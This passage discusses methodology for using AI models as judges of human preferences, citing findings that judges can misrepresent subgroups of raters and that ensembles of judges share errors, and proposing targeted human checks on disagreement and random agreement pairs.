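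The case against using an AI judge is strongest when the researcher wants to know what people like, because a judge can match the majority and still misrepresent a smaller group. Omar and colleagues found that four models passed their test on a set of chatbot safety ratings. When they repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latino raters.

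Using several AI judges doesn't reliably solve this, because they may share the same faults. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests preferences about advertising in chatbot responses. In that test, a majority vote of eight untrained AI judges predicted human votes less well than one small model trained on such votes.

An AI judge that has passed a check on the same kind of prompts can reasonably rate most of the pairs, while people rate two smaller sets. One set contains pairs on which several AI judges disagree. Nakamura and colleagues found that these pairs often divided people too. The other is a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree, because mistakes that all the judges make would not appear in the first set. The researcher should repeat the check whenever the judge's model, instructions or output format changes.
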